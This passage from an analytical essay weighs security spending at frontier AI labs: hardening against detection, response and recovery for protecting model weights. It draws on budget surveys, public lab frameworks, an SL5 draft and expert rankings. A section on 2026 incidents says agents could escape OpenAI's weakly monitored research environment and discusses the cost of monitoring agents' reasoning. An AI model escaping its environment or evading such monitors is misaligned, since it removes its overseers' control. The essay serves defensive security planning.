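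If states still get in 80% of the time and the monitoring works as well against them, the programme is worth $400 million against each of their campaigns, four times its price. A lab that judged the need for it by the falling number of ordinary intrusions would mistakenly cancel it. This seems the most plausible way for hardening to do harm, because having few alerts looks like success.

### How ordinary firms divide the money

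Surveys of ordinary companies don't show prevention taking most of the budget. In a 2020 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, companies put about a fifth of their security budgets into prevention and the rest into detecting attacks, containing them and cleaning up afterward. Deep Instinct, which paid for the survey, sells prevention software and had an interest in that result. In the mid-2010s Gartner, which sells advice to companies that buy security products, predicted that detection and response would take up 60% of company security budgets by 2020, up from well under a third.

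These shares depend heavily on how respondents sort their spending. A program that watches a laptop for suspicious behaviour and stops it can count as prevention or detection. Other surveys don't separate the two. The yearly benchmark from IANS Research and Artico Search, for example, divides budgets by type of expense, such as staff, software and outsourcing. Staff is the largest item, and it includes both engineers who harden servers and analysts who read alerts.

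Ordinary firms' security budgets are also a poor guide for frontier labs. A retailer can repair most of the damage from a break-in, so it makes sense for it to spend heavily on recovery, but a lab can't recall stolen weights. If labs spend a larger share on hardening than retailers do, that alone doesn't show that they spend too much on it.

### What the labs promise in public

The table sorts public security commitments by the five functions from NIST's framework. "Recover" here includes any plan for reducing the harm from a stolen copy. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from frameworks published in 2025. The Anthropic entry combines the company's 2025 safeguards with later policy, and the EU entry describes the code of practice as published in July 2025. A dash means the document makes no clear commitment.

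| Document | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Threat models, outside tests | Access control, approved programs only, egress limit | Monitoring, traps for intruders, bandwidth alarms | Blocking unusual traffic | — |
| OpenAI | Threat models | Layered defences, minimal access, supplier checks | Continuous review of logs | Staff on call day and night | — |
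| Google DeepMind | Capability thresholds that set the security level | By reference to RAND's levels | By reference to RAND's levels | By reference to RAND's levels | — |
| Meta | Threat scenarios | Access for a small group, protection against hacking and theft | — | — | — |
| xAI | — | Enough to stop a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state | — | Telling the police, shutting systems down | — |
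| EU code of practice | A stated security goal, a register of devices holding weights | Encryption, access control, hardened interfaces, staff vetting | Intrusion detection on company devices and networks | Incident handling, reports within five days | Restoring the lab's own systems |
| RAND's levels | Few, known copies, staged thefts at SL4 | Most measures, and nearly all of those new at SL5 | Logs, then anomaly detection and decoys at SL3 | Entries at SL1 and SL2 | Backups |
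| SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues | Supplier lists, risk ratings for jobs | Most controls | Screening of incoming data, tamper checks, insider monitoring | Suspending insiders' access, chips that may erase their data | — |

Some entries could reasonably go in another column, and the length of a commitment doesn't show how much a company spends on it. Companies revise these documents often, and a company with a dash may have made the commitment elsewhere, such as in the disclosures California's SB 53 requires.

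Even so, the table is some evidence against crowding out. If hardening displaced detection, the companies that say the most about hardening should say the least about detection. Instead, Anthropic gives the most detail about both, while Meta and xAI say little about either. Five companies are too few to prove anything, and the pattern may only show that some companies write longer documents. Still, the pattern looks more like a difference in overall effort than a trade-off between hardening and detection.

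The EU code calls for work on hardening, detection, response and recovery. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast its extensive demands on cybersecurity and misuse prevention with how little of the AI Act itself deals with malicious misuse. For recovery, the code requires a company to repair its own systems after a breach, but not to plan for what a thief will do with the weights.

RAND's levels have helped make this gap more common because they leave out planning for harm after a theft, although RAND called such planning important. Google DeepMind uses the levels to describe how well it will protect a model, and such planning does not raise a lab's level.

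### What the SL5 draft leaves out

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is based on the NIST catalogue, which groups security controls into 20 families. The draft covers ten of them and has no section on incident response, audit logging or contingency planning. About seven of its roughly 40 controls are mainly for detection, and most of those are for finding altered hardware or malicious content in incoming data. One is an insider threat programme, which includes closer monitoring of people in more sensitive jobs and a team from several departments to handle cases.

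When a burglar alarm goes off in a protected area, guards have to respond within 5 minutes if sensitive material is lying in the open, or 15 if it is locked away. The draft sets no response time for network alarms. It tells labs to monitor outgoing traffic and refers them to NIST's general controls for system monitoring and incident handling, without adding to those controls.

The draft has an explanation for this apparent focus on prevention. It starts with the measures that take longest to put in place and says that SL5 will also require many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security standards. The planned complete version will build on the US Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information, which cover logging, incident response and contingency planning. The draft also skips families of controls that are mostly preventive, such as staff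 training, maintenance and the protection of storage media. It requires labs to move large files on encrypted disks but has no section on how to handle disks, so a simple preference for prevention probably doesn't explain what it leaves out.

The explanation is incomplete, because the draft counts building an organisation's capabilities among the slow tasks. An experienced team that can investigate a state intrusion on an air-gapped network is such a capability. A lab can't hire and vet that team, then train it on unfamiliar equipment, in the six months the draft allows for activating SL5. By the draft's test, at least this part of detection and response seems to belong in the first version.

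The way the project was organised may help to explain the gap. Its technical side had 100 people in five working groups, for machine, network, software, supply chain and personnel security, and no group was dedicated to detection or response. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief among the contributors, so some of the people who run security at the labs spent time on this. The project's focus is the best public sign that hardening takes up more of the specialists' attention, but it doesn't show how they divide their time in their regular jobs.

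### What experts ranked highest

For *AI Security Priorities*, 14 experts at a workshop rated possible projects for importance, and seven other experts then estimated how much effort each project would take. Incident response playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but were not in the top ten for importance. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

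The importance scores exaggerate differences between projects. Experts rated each project from one to five, and the researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, to match the descriptions the experts had been given. A project's average therefore depends mostly on how many experts gave it a five. Incident response averaged 11.5. A panel of 12 would produce that score with one five, three fours and eight threes. Without the five, the average would fall to about 3.5. Sharing threat intelligence with labs averaged 46.75, which fits a panel of 12 with five fives, six fours and one three.

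Confidential computing scored 42.73 and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights 35.54, so these experts considered some kinds of hardening much more important than incident response playbooks. But they rated threat intelligence, which mainly helps defenders recognise attackers, above both, so the scores don't show a general preference for prevention over detection. The experts seem to have seen playbooks as useful routine work that would make little difference.

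The researchers calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing importance by the product of the effort required and one more than the number of existing efforts. Incident response scored 1.00 and confidential computing 0.02. Confidential computing had nearly four times the importance score, so its divisor must have been nearly 200 times as large. The experts and researchers together therefore judged playbooks to require little effort, to be not yet widely worked on, or both.

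The researchers counted existing efforts using public sources, and they concede that the count misses confidential work inside companies and governments. A playbook for responding to a stolen model is the kind of document a lab would keep to itself, so labs may have done more of this work than the count shows.

Some public work on response exists. According to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), an industry coalition released two guides on the same day in November 2025, one on AI incident response and one on cryptographically signing models, which lets users check that nobody has altered them. Separate groups within the coalition wrote the two guides, so at least here neither kind of work had to wait for the other.

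### What changed after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's research environment was badly watched and easy for agents to escape from. If hardening had crowded out detection there, the environment should have been hard to escape from. The on-call staff let a test continue after an early alert. It isn't clear why, but a wish to keep experiments running explains this better than competition from hardening. Hugging Face also had weaknesses in both hardening and detection.

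Afterwards, OpenAI rebuilt a server and Hugging Face rebuilt infrastructure as preventive measures. Most of the two companies' other changes concerned detection and response. For example, OpenAI added decoys and stricter rules for on-call staff, and Hugging Face made its alerts faster. Labs also moved staff to security work and paused some training and testing.

By the companies' own accounts, most of the new effort went to detection and response, at least at first. These are also the quickest things to change after an incident. A company can write a new on-call rule in a day, while replacing the network architecture takes much longer, so later spending might shift towards hardening.

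The time, staff and chips spent on security seem to have come mainly from research and product work. A paused training run delays the next model, and staff who move to security leave other work undone. Monitoring models' reasoning also takes up chips. Since models read three to ten times as fast as they write, having a monitor of the same size read everything the agents write would add roughly 10% to 33% to the computing the agents use. A smaller monitor would use less. Monitors of either size compete with research for chips, and hardly compete with server hardening at all.

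None of the companies appears to have said that it cancelled hardening work to pay for detection, response and recovery. Their security budgets probably grew after the incidents, which weakens the simplest version of the crowding-out argument, in which all this work competes for a fixed budget. But if the budgets grew only after embarrassing incidents, they may well have been a constraint before then.

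### Other explanations for the gap

Public documents probably understate the labs' detection work, because publicity weakens detection more than it weakens prevention. If a lab announces that two people must approve any access to the weights, a thief still has to corrupt two people. If it announced where its decoys are or what volume of traffic sets off an alarm, the thief could avoid both. Anthropic said in 2025 that its protections included more than 100 controls that combined prevention with detection, but it didn't describe most of them.

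Hardening dominates plans for the next few years because it has long lead times. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that may want the highest levels of protection to plan now for buildings, staff vetting and supplier verification, even if full implementation is years away. These measures are mainly preventive, so a lab that follows this advice will have a hardening programme to show long before it finishes a detection programme for the same network. This does not mean the lab has decided against detection, but the delay is still a problem if someone tries to steal the weights in the meantime.

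Customers are a third influence, and they reward security that protects their own data. A bank that buys access to a model asks for a certificate as proof that the lab protects the bank's data. This gives the lab a reason to maintain access controls, logs and an ordinary incident plan. The bank has much less reason to ask what would happen if somebody stole the model, since its own data would be safe.

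People outside the lab would bear most of the harm from a stolen model, which may explain the missing recovery plans better than crowding out does. Patching software before a thief can attack it mainly protects its users, warning health agencies protects patients, and warning rival labs helps competitors. The lab would pay for the preparation and face the embarrassment of disclosing the theft, while most of the benefit would go to people who are not its customers. It would have just as little reason to pay for a recovery plan if it spent nothing on hardening.
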